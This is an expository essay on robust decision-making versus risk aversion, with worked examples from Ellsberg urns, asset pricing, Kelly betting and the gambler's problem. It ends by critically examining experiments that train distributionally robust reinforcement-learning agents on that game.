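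Blesch and Eisenhauer give an example that contains no taste for safety at all. Someone draws 50 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and then guesses the share of black balls. The payoff is 1 minus the square of the error, and utility equals the payoff. The obvious guess is the share in the sample. A robust guess puts 90 per cent of the weight on that share and 10 per cent on one half. It does better than the sample share when the true share is 0.4 and worse when it is 0.1. Among guesses of this form, the one with the best worst case puts a weight of

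√n / (√n + 1)

on the sample share after n draws. That is 0.876 for 50 draws and 0.986 for 5,000, so the robust correction fades as the data come in.

Showing an agent a longer record of past outcomes can therefore reveal whether uncertainty about the odds was making it cautious, but the test should use single bets. Suppose an agent will bet one dollar on heads at even money a thousand times, using a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. Its average gain is 200 dollars, the same as with a coin known to land heads 60 per cent of the time, but the standard deviation is about 200 dollars instead of 31. An ordinary risk-averse agent would therefore also prefer the known coin, and would become less cautious as it learned the other coin's bias.

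If the agent stays wary, it is harder to tell whether it dislikes risk or has a doubt that the data don't settle. *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) studies a consumer who updates by Bayes' law over several models of economic growth and their parameters. The consumer also doubts the specification of those models, and so slants the probabilities pessimistically, towards a model with long-lasting risks to growth. An agent can therefore keep learning and remain pessimistic. The consumer's pessimism depends on the history of the economy and affects prices more strongly in bad times, which a fixed taste for safety wouldn't by itself produce.

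### When behaviour can't tell them apart

An observer who can't vary the data may have only a list of choices to go on. Strzalecki shows how little this can reveal. He studies multiplier preferences, which Hansen and Sargent introduced in economics. They apply the penalised worst case behind entropic risk to utility, with θ in place of 1/β:

V(f) = min over p of ( E_p[u(f)] + θ · KL(p, q) )

A larger θ means more trust in the nominal distribution q, and when θ is infinite the agent simply maximises expected utility.

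Suppose every available bet is on Ellsberg's urn B. One agent has utility proportional to money but doubts its even-odds estimate, with θ = 100 dollars. Another agent trusts the same estimate completely but is risk-averse, with entropic utility and β = 0.01. By the dual representation, the two agents value each bet on the urn identically. Both value a 100-dollar bet on red at 38 dollars, for example. An observer therefore can't tell the agents apart from their bets on this urn, however many bets the observer records.

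A single bet on urn A can tell the two agents apart. The doubting agent knows that urn's contents, so it values the bet at 50 dollars, while the risk-averse agent still values it at 38. An observer trying to distinguish them therefore needs two sources of uncertainty, one with odds the agent trusts and one with odds it may doubt.

Strzalecki turns this into a way to measure both attitudes in the same person. The observer asks what sure sum the person considers as good as a bet on urn A, and uses the answer to fit the utility function. The sure sum for a bet on urn B then gives θ. Suppose a person with no other wealth names 25 dollars for urn A and 16 for urn B. The first answer fits square-root utility, since (½ · √100)² = 25, and the second then implies that θ is about 12.2. The value of θ depends on the scale of the utility function, just as β depends on the unit of money. The method also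 assumes that the observer has chosen the right form for the person's utility, and fitting a more flexible form takes more questions.

The difficulty is greatest for multiplier preferences. Strzalecki's main theorem shows that, within a broad class of preferences that allow for doubt, only these obey Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same in some event, changing that shared payoff shouldn't change which bet the agent prefers. Maxmin agents can break the principle. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A maxmin agent that allows every possible mix prefers a bet on red, which wins a third of the time, to a bet on black, which may never win. If yellow is added as a winning color to both bets, the agent switches, because black-or-yellow always wins two-thirds of the time while red-or-yellow may win only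 a third. No expected-utility agent reverses its choice like this, however risk-averse it is, so well-chosen bets can sometimes reveal doubt even with a single urn.

### The same prices, read two ways

Economists met the identification problem in stock prices. In the postwar American data used in QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?*, stocks returned an average of 2.27 per cent a quarter and the safe asset 0.32 per cent. A common explanation for the gap is that investors demand a premium for risk, but a premium this large implies a great deal of risk aversion. Thomas Tallarini matched the data in 2000 with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 50, assuming that consumption follows a random walk. A person with constant relative risk aversion of that size would pay 8.7 per cent of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent of it. Robert Lucas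 objected that nobody had found risk aversion this high in how people diversify their investments or choose insurance deductibles.

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, the paper on which the lecture is based, reinterpret the coefficient as a measure of doubt. Write A for the coefficient and γ, as before, for the discount factor. In the lecture's version, a consumer who trusts the model and has risk aversion A ranks consumption plans in exactly the same way as one with ordinary logarithmic utility (A = 1) who doubts the model, if

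θ = 1 / ( (1 − γ)(A − 1) )

With γ = 0.995, a coefficient of 50 corresponds to θ = 4.1. Both consumers would pay the same price for every asset, so prices can't show which one better describes investors.

Barillas and colleagues therefore ask whether the doubt would be reasonable. They imagine a statistician who has to decide between the consumer's nominal model and its worst-case model, and calculate how often the statistician would choose wrongly. The random-walk model has consumption growing by 0.495 per cent a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the worst case lowers average growth by w standard deviations and the record covers T quarters, the error rate is

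Φ( −w√T / 2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 235 quarters of data, an error rate of 10 per cent corresponds to w = 0.167, which lowers growth from 0.495 to about 0.411 per cent a quarter. A consumer with logarithmic utility who guards against that small change acts as if its risk aversion were 34.

Doubt of this size still doesn't account for the whole premium. A coefficient of 50 requires a worst case that the statistician would mistake for the nominal model only about 3 per cent of the time, and it's less clear that a sensible investor would fear a model that the data would usually rule out. But another result supports interpreting the coefficient as doubt. If consumption instead fluctuates around a fixed trend, matching the premium takes a much larger coefficient (QuantEcon's text gives about 75, but its table implies more than 200), even though a person's taste for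 risk shouldn't depend on which statistical model an economist chooses. The error rate needed to match the premium is almost the same for both models.

Doubt calibrated this way should decrease with more data. If the error rate is held fixed, four times as much data halves the allowed reduction in growth.

The two readings lead to different advice even though they imply the same prices. QuantEcon calculates that, at the 10 per cent error rate, the consumer would give up the equivalent of about 8.9 per cent of consumption to replace the random-walk path with a smooth one that it trusts completely. If the consumer is risk-averse, that is the value of removing the fluctuations. If the consumer doubts the model, removing the fluctuations is worth only about 0.25 per cent of consumption, and nearly all the rest is the value of removing the doubt. A government that took the prices as evidence of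 risk aversion might spend heavily on smoothing the economy when the consumer wanted assurance about long-run growth.

Saving behaviour is similarly ambiguous. In QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model*, consumers who doubt their income forecasts to different degrees all save exactly as much as one who trusts the forecast completely, because their different discount factors offset their doubt. An economist who assumed they were all equally patient would misjudge how much they doubted their forecasts.

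Changes in the uncertainty premium over time may help distinguish robustness from risk aversion. Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, model an investor who fears that low growth will last and that high growth won't, so the premium varies with the state of the economy. Risk aversion can also produce a varying premium if the risks themselves vary, so this pattern suggests robustness but doesn't establish it. Strzalecki proposes a more direct test, which is to measure θ in individuals with the two urns and compare it with the value inferred from market prices.

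## The gambler's problem, solved for each kind of agent

A gambler has 25 dollars, wants 50, and can bet whole dollars on heads at even money. This is the gambler's problem with the goal halved. In bold play, the gambler stakes as much as is useful, here all 25 dollars, so the game ends after one toss. In timid play, the gambler stakes one dollar at a time until the balance reaches 0 or 50.

### Bold and timid play with a known coin

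Let p be the chance of heads and q = 1 − p the chance of tails. From 25 dollars, bold play wins with probability p. For timid play, let f(x) be the chance of reaching 50 from a balance of x. After one toss the balance is x + 1 or x − 1, so

f(x) = p · f(x + 1) + q · f(x − 1)

which rearranges to

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) · [f(x) − f(x − 1)]

Each extra dollar therefore adds q/p times as much to the chance of winning as the dollar before it. Adding up these steps, with f(0) = 0 and f(50) = 1, gives

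f(x) = (1 − (q/p)^x) / (1 − (q/p)^50)

and at the halfway point this simplifies to 1 / (1 + (q/p)^25).

| Chance of heads | Timid play wins | Bold play wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99996 | 0.6 |
| 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.00004 | 0.4 |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, point to the total amount staked as the explanation. Each dollar staked changes the balance by 2p − 1 dollars on average, and the average final balance is 50 times the chance of winning, so

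chance of winning = [25 + (2p − 1) × average total staked] / 50

Bold play stakes 25 dollars in total. Timid play stakes about 125 dollars on average, whether p is 0.6 or 0.4. With timid play, the gambler wins about the 25 dollars needed on average when p is 0.6, and loses about the 25 dollars held at the start when p is 0.4. The gambler should therefore stake as little as possible in total with a bad coin and as much as possible with a good one.

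Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that bold play is optimal when the coin is unfavourable. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, credits Sheldon Ross with the matching result for one-dollar stakes and a favourable coin. Both proofs can use a test from Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a chapter of an online probability textbook. If a policy wins with probability V(x) from each balance x, it is optimal as long as

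p · V(x + s) + q · V(x − s) ≤ V(x)

for every balance x and permitted stake s. In words, the gambler can't gain by staking s once and then returning to the policy. If no single departure helps, no series of departures helps either.

For timid play with p above one half, the condition reduces to

p · (q/p)^s + q · (p/q)^s ≥ 1

The left side is a convex function of s that equals 1 at s = 0 and s = 1, so it is at least 1 for every larger stake, and timid play passes the test. If p is below one half, the same algebra reverses the inequality, and every larger stake improves on timid play.

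Under bold play, a gambler whose balance is a fraction x of the goal wins with probability B(x), where B(x) = p · B(2x) for x up to one half and B(x) = p + q · B(2x − 1) above that. With p = 0.4, the chance of winning is 0.16 at a quarter of the goal, 0.4 at half and 0.64 at three quarters. A gambler at the halfway point who stakes only a quarter of the goal and plays boldly afterwards wins with probability 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352, which is 0.048 less than by playing boldly throughout.

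The two formulas for B turn any comparison of this kind into p or q times another comparison on a doubled scale, sometimes with an added term that is q − p times a probability. After enough doublings, the balances are all 0 or 1, and the comparison is zero. The loss from departing once is therefore a sum of terms that can't be negative when tails is at least as likely as heads. In the example, the only term is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.048. Because B is continuous, the conclusion that the loss can't be negative when tails is at least as likely as heads extends to balances that never reach 0 or 1.

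Other policies can tie with bold play. With 30 dollars and a 0.4 coin, a stake of 5 and a stake of 20 both lead to a 46.5 per cent chance of reaching 50, so a small stake there doesn't show that the gambler thinks the coin is favourable. The halfway point is more informative. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1973), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, note that from half of an even goal, staking everything is the only optimal choice with an unfavourable coin and staking one unit is the only optimal choice with a favourable one. (The goal has to be more than two units.)

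Timid play is also slow, taking about 125 tosses on average from 25 dollars. With a limit of 50 tosses, it would reach the goal only about 2 per cent of the time, even at p = 0.6. Discounting also reduces the value of timid play, to about 0.33 at γ = 0.99, while bold play is still worth 0.6. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, give a compromise for a gambler with 100 dollars who wants 200. Staking roughly a tenth of the balance on each toss of a coin with p = 0.6 wins 99.99 per cent of the time and takes about 45 tosses on average, compared with 500 for timid play. The rest of this section assumes unlimited time and no discounting in the game with a goal.

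### The robust gambler switches at 0.5

Now suppose the gambler doesn't know p but has a range for it, and plans for the worst model in that range. The adversary can change the coin's bias but not the rules, so a lost one-dollar bet still costs one dollar. The robust Bellman equation is

v(x) = max over s of min over p of [ p · v(x + s) + (1 − p) · v(x − s) ]

with v(0) = 0 and v(50) = 1. More money never lowers the chance of reaching the goal, so v(x + s) is at least v(x − s), and the lowest p in the range is the worst one at every balance and for every stake. An adversary that may pick a new coin before each toss can therefore do no more harm than one that must keep the same coin throughout.

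The robust problem reduces to the ordinary one, solved for the lowest bias in the range, so the upper end of the range has no effect. The gambler plays timidly if the lowest bias is above 0.5 and boldly if it is below 0.5.

A small change in the range can thus have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose the gambler's estimate is 0.6 with a margin of 0.09 either way. The lowest bias is then 0.51, so the gambler plays timidly and almost always wins if the estimate is right. With a margin of 0.11, the lowest bias is 0.49, so the gambler stakes all 25 dollars and wins only 60 per cent of the time if the estimate is right.

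If the estimate is 0.6 but the bias could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the robust gambler again plays boldly. Under the nominal model, its chance of ruin is 40 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent, and the standard deviation of its return rises from 0.006 to 0.49, so robustness has made the agent take a much larger gamble. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) use this game to test their algorithm in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and nevertheless call the robust policy "conservative". The word is fair if it means protecting the gambler against a bad coin, because at p = 0.4 bold play still wins 40 per cent of the time, while timid play is almost certain to lose.

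The argument holds only if the lower limit is the same at every balance. Schweinsberg reports a result by Dubins that bold play need not be optimal when the chance of heads depends on the gambler's balance, even if that chance is always below one half. An agent that estimates the coin separately at each balance, without knowing that it is the same coin, will get different lower limits at different balances, and its best policy may be neither bold nor timid.

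An agent that plans for the worst model also does not choose compromises. One such compromise is to stake 20 dollars first and keep 5 in reserve, then play boldly from 45 after a win and timidly from 5 after a loss.

| Policy | Wins at 0.6 | Wins at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Timid play | 0.99996 | 0.00004 |
| Bold play | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stake 20 first | 0.92 | 0.32 |

Compared with bold play, the compromise lowers the chance of winning by 8 percentage points with the bad coin and raises it by 32 with the good one. If the coin must be one of these two, the compromise's largest regret is about 0.08, against 0.40 for either of the other policies. A worst-model planner still chooses bold play, because its chance of winning with the bad coin is 0.4 under bold play and 0.32 under the compromise.

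Berry and colleagues show that a reserve can do even better if the gambler can stake any fraction of a dollar. Their policy holds back a tiny reserve and plays almost boldly with the rest, staking very small amounts only when the balance is near zero. With a bad coin, holding back the reserve barely lowers the chance of winning. With a good coin, the gambler can lose everything else and still rebuild from the reserve, however small it is, because the stakes shrink along with the balance. One policy can therefore come arbitrarily close to the best possible result for every bias at once. A gambler at the halfway point who thinks biases of 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely can win about 70 per cent of the time, as often as one who learns the bias before starting.

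This fails with whole-dollar stakes, since a gambler down to the last dollar reaches 50 only a third of the time even at p = 0.6. Berry and colleagues also give an example in which not knowing p changes the optimal stake. A gambler has 5 units and wants 8. Staking 1 unit is optimal for any known p. If p is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, their computer calculations show that the gambler should stake 3 instead.

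### Why static risk aversion changes nothing here

Now return to a gambler that knows p is 0.6 and dislikes risk. Every finished game returns 1 or 0, so a policy's return has only one feature that can vary, the chance w of winning. Applied to the whole return, the risk measures become functions of w:

- Average utility is u(0) + w · [u(1) − u(0)].
- CVaR is 1 − (1 − w)/α, or zero if that is negative.
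- Entropic risk is −(1/β) · ln(1 − w + w · e^(−β)).

None of these scores falls as w rises, so a policy with the best chance of winning also has the best score, however risk-averse the agent is. Only two returns are possible, so the agent can't give up some chance of winning in exchange for a safer middle result. If a gambler believes the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and switches from timid to bold play, a static risk measure of this kind can't be the reason.

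But CVaR can leave the agent indifferent between policies. If the gambler wins each flip with probability 0.4, no policy starting from 25 dollars reaches the goal more than 40 per cent of the time. With α = 0.5, the worst half of cases therefore contains only losses, and every policy scores zero.

A variance penalty is an exception, since it can penalize an improvement. With a 0.4 coin and λ = 2, bold play scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, while timid play scores almost exactly zero. The agent would choose timid play, which almost always ends in ruin, because its outcome has almost no variance.

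Nested CVaR behaves quite differently. With α = 2/3, it treats the 0.6 chance of heads at each toss as 0.4, as CVaR did with the ticket's chance of winning. The gambler's equation becomes

v(x) = max over s of [ 0.4 · v(x + s) + 0.6 · v(x − s) ]

which is the robust gambler's equation for a lowest bias of 0.4. The agent therefore stakes all 25 dollars, although it knows the coin is favourable. Its own attitude to risk, applied once to the whole return, would favour timid play by 0.9999 to 0.4.

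Nested CVaR turns a 0.6 chance of heads into 1 − 0.4/α, which falls below one half when α is less than 0.8. Below that level, applying risk aversion at every toss makes the agent accept a 40 per cent chance of ruin that it could have avoided. Entropic risk doesn't have this effect, because its nested and static versions agree when there is no discounting. A gambler that plans against an adversary with a Kullback-Leibler penalty therefore keeps playing timidly at 0.6, however small the penalty. So the switch away from timid play at 0.5 depends on giving the adversary a fresh allowance at every toss.

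Worst-outcome planning does not determine the stake. Under any policy, a long enough run of tails ruins the gambler, so every policy has a worst return of zero. Declining to bet would also return zero, since the balance would never reach 50. A program that uses this criterion will therefore stake whatever its tie-breaking rule selects. The same is true of nested CVaR when α is 0.4 or less, and of a robust gambler whose range of possible coins includes one that never lands heads.

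### Paying out the final balance

Risk aversion can affect the gambler's bets more if the payout is the final balance. Suppose there is no goal. The gambler can stake any amount on heads, including nothing, and keeps whatever remains after a fixed number of tosses.

At p = 0.6, each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, so an agent that maximises its expected balance stakes everything on every toss. After ten tosses, 25 dollars becomes about 155 on average, but the gambler ends with nothing 99.4 per cent of the time. The average comes entirely from the 0.6 per cent chance of ten heads in a row, which pays 25,600 dollars.

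An agent with logarithmic utility stakes a fraction k of its balance to maximise

p · ln(1 + k) + q · ln(1 − k)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + k) = q/(1 − k), so k = p − q = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly fraction, which John Kelly published in 1956. When p = 0.6, the gambler bets 20 per cent of the balance, or 5 dollars out of 25, and the average logarithm of the balance grows by 0.0201 per toss. After ten tosses, the average balance is 37 dollars. The typical result of six heads leaves 30.58 dollars, and ten tails would leave 2.68.

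The Kelly fraction is positive for any favourable coin. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) proves that a Kelly gambler offered many bets at once stakes nothing only if none of them has a positive average return. A smooth, risk-averse utility function can make the stake small, but a gambler that stakes nothing on a coin it knows is favourable must have some other objective.

A worst-outcome planner stakes nothing at any bias below 1, because the worst result of the next toss is losing the whole stake. An agent that uses CVaR with α = 2/3 on a single toss also stakes nothing, because its score falls by 20 cents for each dollar staked. With α above 0.8, it would stake everything.

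A robust, risk-neutral gambler also stakes all or nothing. It stakes everything if the lowest bias is above 0.5, because each dollar staked then raises the worst-case average, and nothing if the lowest bias is below 0.5. The same uncertainty about the bias therefore has opposite effects in the two games. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, the agent stakes its whole balance when it needs 50 dollars and nothing when it can keep what it has.

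An agent can also be both robust and risk-averse. A robust gambler with logarithmic utility uses the lowest bias in its range in the Kelly formula, so with a range of 0.55 to 0.65 it stakes 10 per cent of its money, instead of the 20 per cent it would stake if it knew p was 0.6. If p is really 0.6, the smaller stake lowers growth from 0.020 to 0.015 per toss. If p is 0.55, the gambler's money grows at 0.005 per toss, whereas it would shrink very slightly with a 20 per cent stake.

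Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, find the same trade-off in a simulated race with 20 horses, where the gambler bets on which horses finish in the first two. They let each outcome's probability differ from its estimate by up to 26 per cent of that estimate. If the estimates were exactly right, the gambler's wealth grew at 2.2 per cent with robust bets and 4.3 per cent with ordinary Kelly bets. In each strategy's worst case, it grew at 0.7 per cent with the robust bets and shrank at 2.2 per cent with the ordinary ones. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) reports that over 15 seasons of real races at Tokyo Racecourse, a robust method staked much less than ordinary Kelly betting and earned the highest returns of the methods compared. Lower stakes accompanied better returns because the estimated odds were uncertain.

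People don't follow any of these rules closely. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, 25 dollars each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. They told the players that heads had a 60 per cent chance and that there was a maximum payout, which turned out to be 250 dollars. The average stake was 15 per cent of the balance, but individual stakes varied erratically. Eighteen players staked everything on a single toss, and 28 per cent of all players went bust.

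An all-in bet on heads is consistent with maximising expected value, but it doesn't rule out risk aversion. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that a player with logarithmic utility may stake more than the Kelly fraction of the money in the game if they have other wealth. For example, a player with 25 dollars in the game and 100 in the bank has 125 dollars in total, and the Kelly fraction of 20 per cent of that is 25 dollars, all the money in the game. Neither explanation covers the players who bet everything on tails.

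### What each agent should do

The table gives the stake each kind of agent chooses when it has 25 dollars. In the last column, the game ends after one toss and pays the final balance. The first five agents trust an estimate of 0.6. In the goal column, the gambler with logarithmic utility is assumed to have a little money outside the game, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

| Agent | Stake when the goal is 50 | Stake when the final balance is paid |
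|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 25 |
| Logarithmic utility | 1 | 5 |
| Static CVaR, α = 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 2/3 | 25 | 0 |
| Worst-outcome planner | Any | 0 |
| Robust, risk-neutral, bias 0.4 to 0.6 | 25 | 0 |
| Robust, risk-neutral, bias 0.55 to 0.65 | 1 | 25 |
| Robust, logarithmic utility, bias 0.55 to 0.65 | 1 | 2.50 |

Four of these agents stake zero in the last column, so refusing to bet is poor evidence for any one of them. Intermediate stakes can also mislead. A gambler that has constant relative risk aversion of 2 and trusts the 0.6 estimate stakes $2.53, only 3 cents more than the robust gambler in the last row.

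Static CVaR differs from the robust agent with the wider range in the goal column, but nested CVaR matches that robust agent in both games. With more data, nested CVaR and the robust agent can behave differently. If the robust gambler's range comes from a confidence interval and the share of heads stays at 60 per cent, the lower limit eventually rises above 0.5. The robust gambler then cuts its stake from 25 dollars to 1 in the game with a goal, and raises it from nothing to 25 in the game that pays the final balance. The nested CVaR gambler changes neither stake.

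## What experiments on the gambler's problem show

Since 2021, several groups have used the gambler's problem to test algorithms that learn a robust policy from data. Typically, a robust agent trains with one coin and then plays with others, and the researchers compare how often it wins with how often an ordinary agent does. Based on the game's solution, an agent that plans for a range of coins, including some with a probability of heads below 0.5, should bet boldly. It should therefore win more often than the ordinary agent with bad coins and less often with good ones.

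### The first experiments

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learns only from a record of past play by another policy. They used a Kullback-Leibler set and proved that the learned policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n data points, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. In their simulations, the robust learner did better than non-robust ones. Later papers reused both the game and their analysis.

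In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) gave the agent a simulator instead of a record. For every combination of balance and stake, the agent drew N possible next balances and used the observed frequencies as its nominal model. It then repeated the robust backup until the values settled. The goal was 100 dollars, the starting balance was random, and the training coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time. One version used a chi-square set of radius 0.2 and another used a total-variation set of radius 0.4. The researchers trained agents with N at 100, 500 and 3,000, then tested them with other coins and recorded the share of wins in 1,000 trials.

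The ordinary policy's winning rate fell drastically as the coin's bias dropped below 0.6. The robust policy held up better, and the learned versions performed almost as well as it did once N was large enough. This is expected, because both sets contain unfavourable coins. The chi-square set reaches down to a bias of 0.38. The total-variation set reaches down to 0.2 if the distance includes the factor of one half used earlier, and to 0.4 if it doesn't; papers differ on whether to include it.

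The robust policy has an advantage only when the coin's probability of heads is below one half, so Panaganti and Kalathil's description of it as consistently better when the coin changes can't be true of every coin worse than 0.6. If the probability is 0.55 and there is no discounting or time limit, one-dollar bets win about 95 per cent of games from a random starting balance, while bold play wins about 55 per cent.

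### Four sets and four coins

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. Their gambler starts with a random balance and tries to reach 50 dollars in at most 50 bets. Stakes are whole dollars and can be zero. Unless stated otherwise, the training coin has a bias of 0.6. The agent plans backwards from the last bet, drawing N fresh samples for every balance and stake at each of the 50 steps. The researchers tested it with total-variation, chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein uncertainty sets.

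They first raised N from 100 to 5,000 and measured how far the learned policy fell short of the best robust policy for the same set. The shortfall shrank towards zero for all four sets. In a separate test with N at 100, they varied the radius from 0.1 to 0.4, and the shortfall changed roughly as their theory predicted. Both experiments measure how well the algorithm solves the robust problem it is given, not whether solving that problem is useful.

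The next test used the Wasserstein set with N = 1,000 and radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Agents with the smaller radii performed much like the ordinary agent. As the radius grew, the agents won more often with coins of 0.5 or lower. The ordinary agent did best with the 0.6 coin because it had trained on that coin.

Finally, Xu and colleagues trained all four kinds of robust agent with a radius of 0.2 on several coins and explained the results by the lowest bias each set contains:

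- Training coin below 0.5: the ordinary and robust agents learn the same kind of policy, and its winning rate equals the bias of whatever coin they later play with.
- Training coin of 0.6: the ordinary agent bets one dollar at a time, so its winning rate rises steeply in an S-shaped curve as the test coin improves. The four sets all include coins below 0.5, so the robust agents still learn the policy from the first case, which the paper calls "the conservative betting strategy".
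- Training coin of 0.7: some sets include coins below 0.5 and others don't, so the robust agents behave differently from one another.
- Training coin far above 0.5: all four robust agents end up with the ordinary agent's strategy.

For the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets, anyone can check this account by calculating the lowest bias. If the nominal bias is q and the radius is r, the chi-square set contains every bias p with

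|p − q| ≤ √( r · q · (1 − q) )

The Kullback-Leibler limit has no such simple formula but is easy to find numerically. The table also gives the total-variation limit for an adversary that can change only the coin.

| Nominal coin | Chi-square, radius 0.2 | Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.2 | Total variation, radius 0.2, coin only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.381 | 0.287 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.495 | 0.394 | 0.5 |
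| 0.8 | 0.621 | 0.517 | 0.6 |

The figures fit the explanation well. At 0.6 every limit is below one half, and at 0.8 every limit is above it. At 0.7 the Kullback-Leibler agent should clearly play boldly. But the chi-square agent's limit is only 0.005 below the switching point of one half, and the total-variation agent's limit is exactly one half, where all policies that play on to the end win equally often.

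Sampling error matters in such close cases. With 1,000 samples of a 0.7 coin, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 0.014, nearly three times the chi-square agent's margin. The agent also estimates the coin separately for each balance, stake and step, because it has no information that the same coin decides every bet. When N is 1,000, Xu and colleagues' agent receives about 34 million tosses, enough to estimate the bias almost perfectly, but it uses only 1,000 of them for each estimate. Its lower limits therefore vary from balance to balance, and sampling error alone may lead it to play boldly at some balances and not at others.

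### Why the winning rate equals the coin's bias

It may seem odd that bold play with a 0.4 coin wins 40 per cent of the time when the starting balance is random. The reason is a neat property of the policy. Take a balance x below 25 and pair it with x + 25. From x, the gambler stakes everything, reaching 2x on heads and 0 on tails. From x + 25, the gambler stakes 25 − x, reaching 50 on heads and 2x on tails. If p is the bias and B(2x) is the chance of winning from 2x, the two chances are

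p · B(2x) and p + (1 − p) · B(2x)

which add up to p + B(2x). The average for the pair is therefore halfway between p and B(2x). If balances are spread evenly between 0 and 50, the doubled balances are too, so the overall average A satisfies A = p/2 + A/2, which gives A = p.

With whole dollars, the result is almost exact. Averaged over starting balances from 1 to 49, bold play wins 39.8 per cent of the time with a 0.4 coin and 60.2 per cent with a 0.6 coin. The limit of 50 bets makes no practical difference, because each bold bet has at least a 40 per cent chance of ending the game with either coin.

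### What "conservative" can mean here

The robust agents' winning rates follow the coin's bias, as they do under bold play, so the "conservative betting strategy" can't be one of small stakes. Even the policies that tie with bold play bet everything when the gambler has 25 dollars.

The word "cautious" fits the robust gambler better if it refers to the total amount staked during the game. The earlier formula linking this total to the chance of winning implies that a policy that wins as often as the coin lands heads must stake an average of 25 dollars per game. One-dollar bets continued to the end stake an average of about 115 dollars with a 0.6 coin. The robust gambler therefore risks less money in total on an unfavourable coin, but does so through a few large bets.

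The strategy widens the spread of returns under the nominal model, so it is not conservative in the sense of risk aversion either. The spread can be calculated from the published curves, since a return of 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of √(w(1 − w)), where w is the winning rate. With a 0.6 coin, a random start and no limit on the number of bets, the standard deviation is 0.20 for one-dollar play, which wins 96 per cent of the time, and 0.49 for bold play, which wins 60 per cent.

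### The limit on the number of bets

Xu and colleagues say that betting one dollar at a time is the only optimal policy for an ordinary agent when the coin is favourable. That is true with unlimited bets, but their game allows only 50. Fifty one-dollar bets on a 0.6 coin gain 10 dollars on average, so a gambler who needs 25 will usually fall short. Averaged over all starting balances, one-dollar play reaches the goal within 50 bets only about 24 per cent of the time, far less often than bold play.

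A gambler who starts with 25 dollars can do much better by staking 5 each time:

| Policy from 25 dollars, 0.6 coin | Wins within 50 bets |
|---|---|
| Stake 1 each time | 2% |
| Stake 25 once | 60% |
| Stake 5 each time | 85% |

An agent that has solved the 50-bet problem must therefore win at least 85 per cent of the time from 25 dollars, so it can't be betting one dollar at a time or betting everything. The main comparison still holds, because the ordinary agent stakes less than the robust one at that balance, but the paper's explanation describes a different game from the one the agents played. The usual one-dollar policy would also fall short with 100 bets, because they gain only 20 dollars on average.

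### Models in which the gambler suddenly goes bankrupt

The account of the four coins treats each uncertainty set as a range of biases, which is correct only for the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets. Xu and colleagues define the total-variation and Wasserstein sets over all possible next balances, including ones that the rules of the game forbid. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, an adversary can move 0.2 of probability from the best outcome of a bet to a balance of zero, whatever the stake, so even a gambler who stakes nothing loses everything one time in five.

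An agent that guards against this has a strong reason to finish quickly, however good the coin is. Suppose the nominal coin wins with probability 0.8 and the gambler has 25 dollars. In the worst model, a one-dollar bet wins with probability 0.6, loses with probability 0.2 and bankrupts the gambler with probability 0.2. Reaching 50 dollars takes at least 25 such bets, and the chance of surviving that many is 0.4 per cent. Staking all 25 dollars at once reaches 50 with probability 0.6.

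No smaller opening stake can match that. From any balance below 50 dollars, a bet reaches the goal with probability at most 0.6, and it loses but leaves the gambler in play with probability at most 0.2, so the chance of success is at most 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. A gambler who opens with less than 25 dollars has to win another bet after the first, and the same reasoning caps the chance of success at about 0.56. The agent should therefore stake all 25 dollars on a coin that is favourable even under its worst model. The same is true if the coin's nominal probability of heads is 0.9, or even 1.

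This is hard to reconcile with the finding that all four robust agents adopt the ordinary strategy when the training coin is good enough. The program may have let the adversary change only the coin, or the set may have differed from the definition in some other way. If the agents did plan for sudden bankruptcy, their bold play with the 0.6 coin has two possible causes, and playing with other coins tests only one of them.

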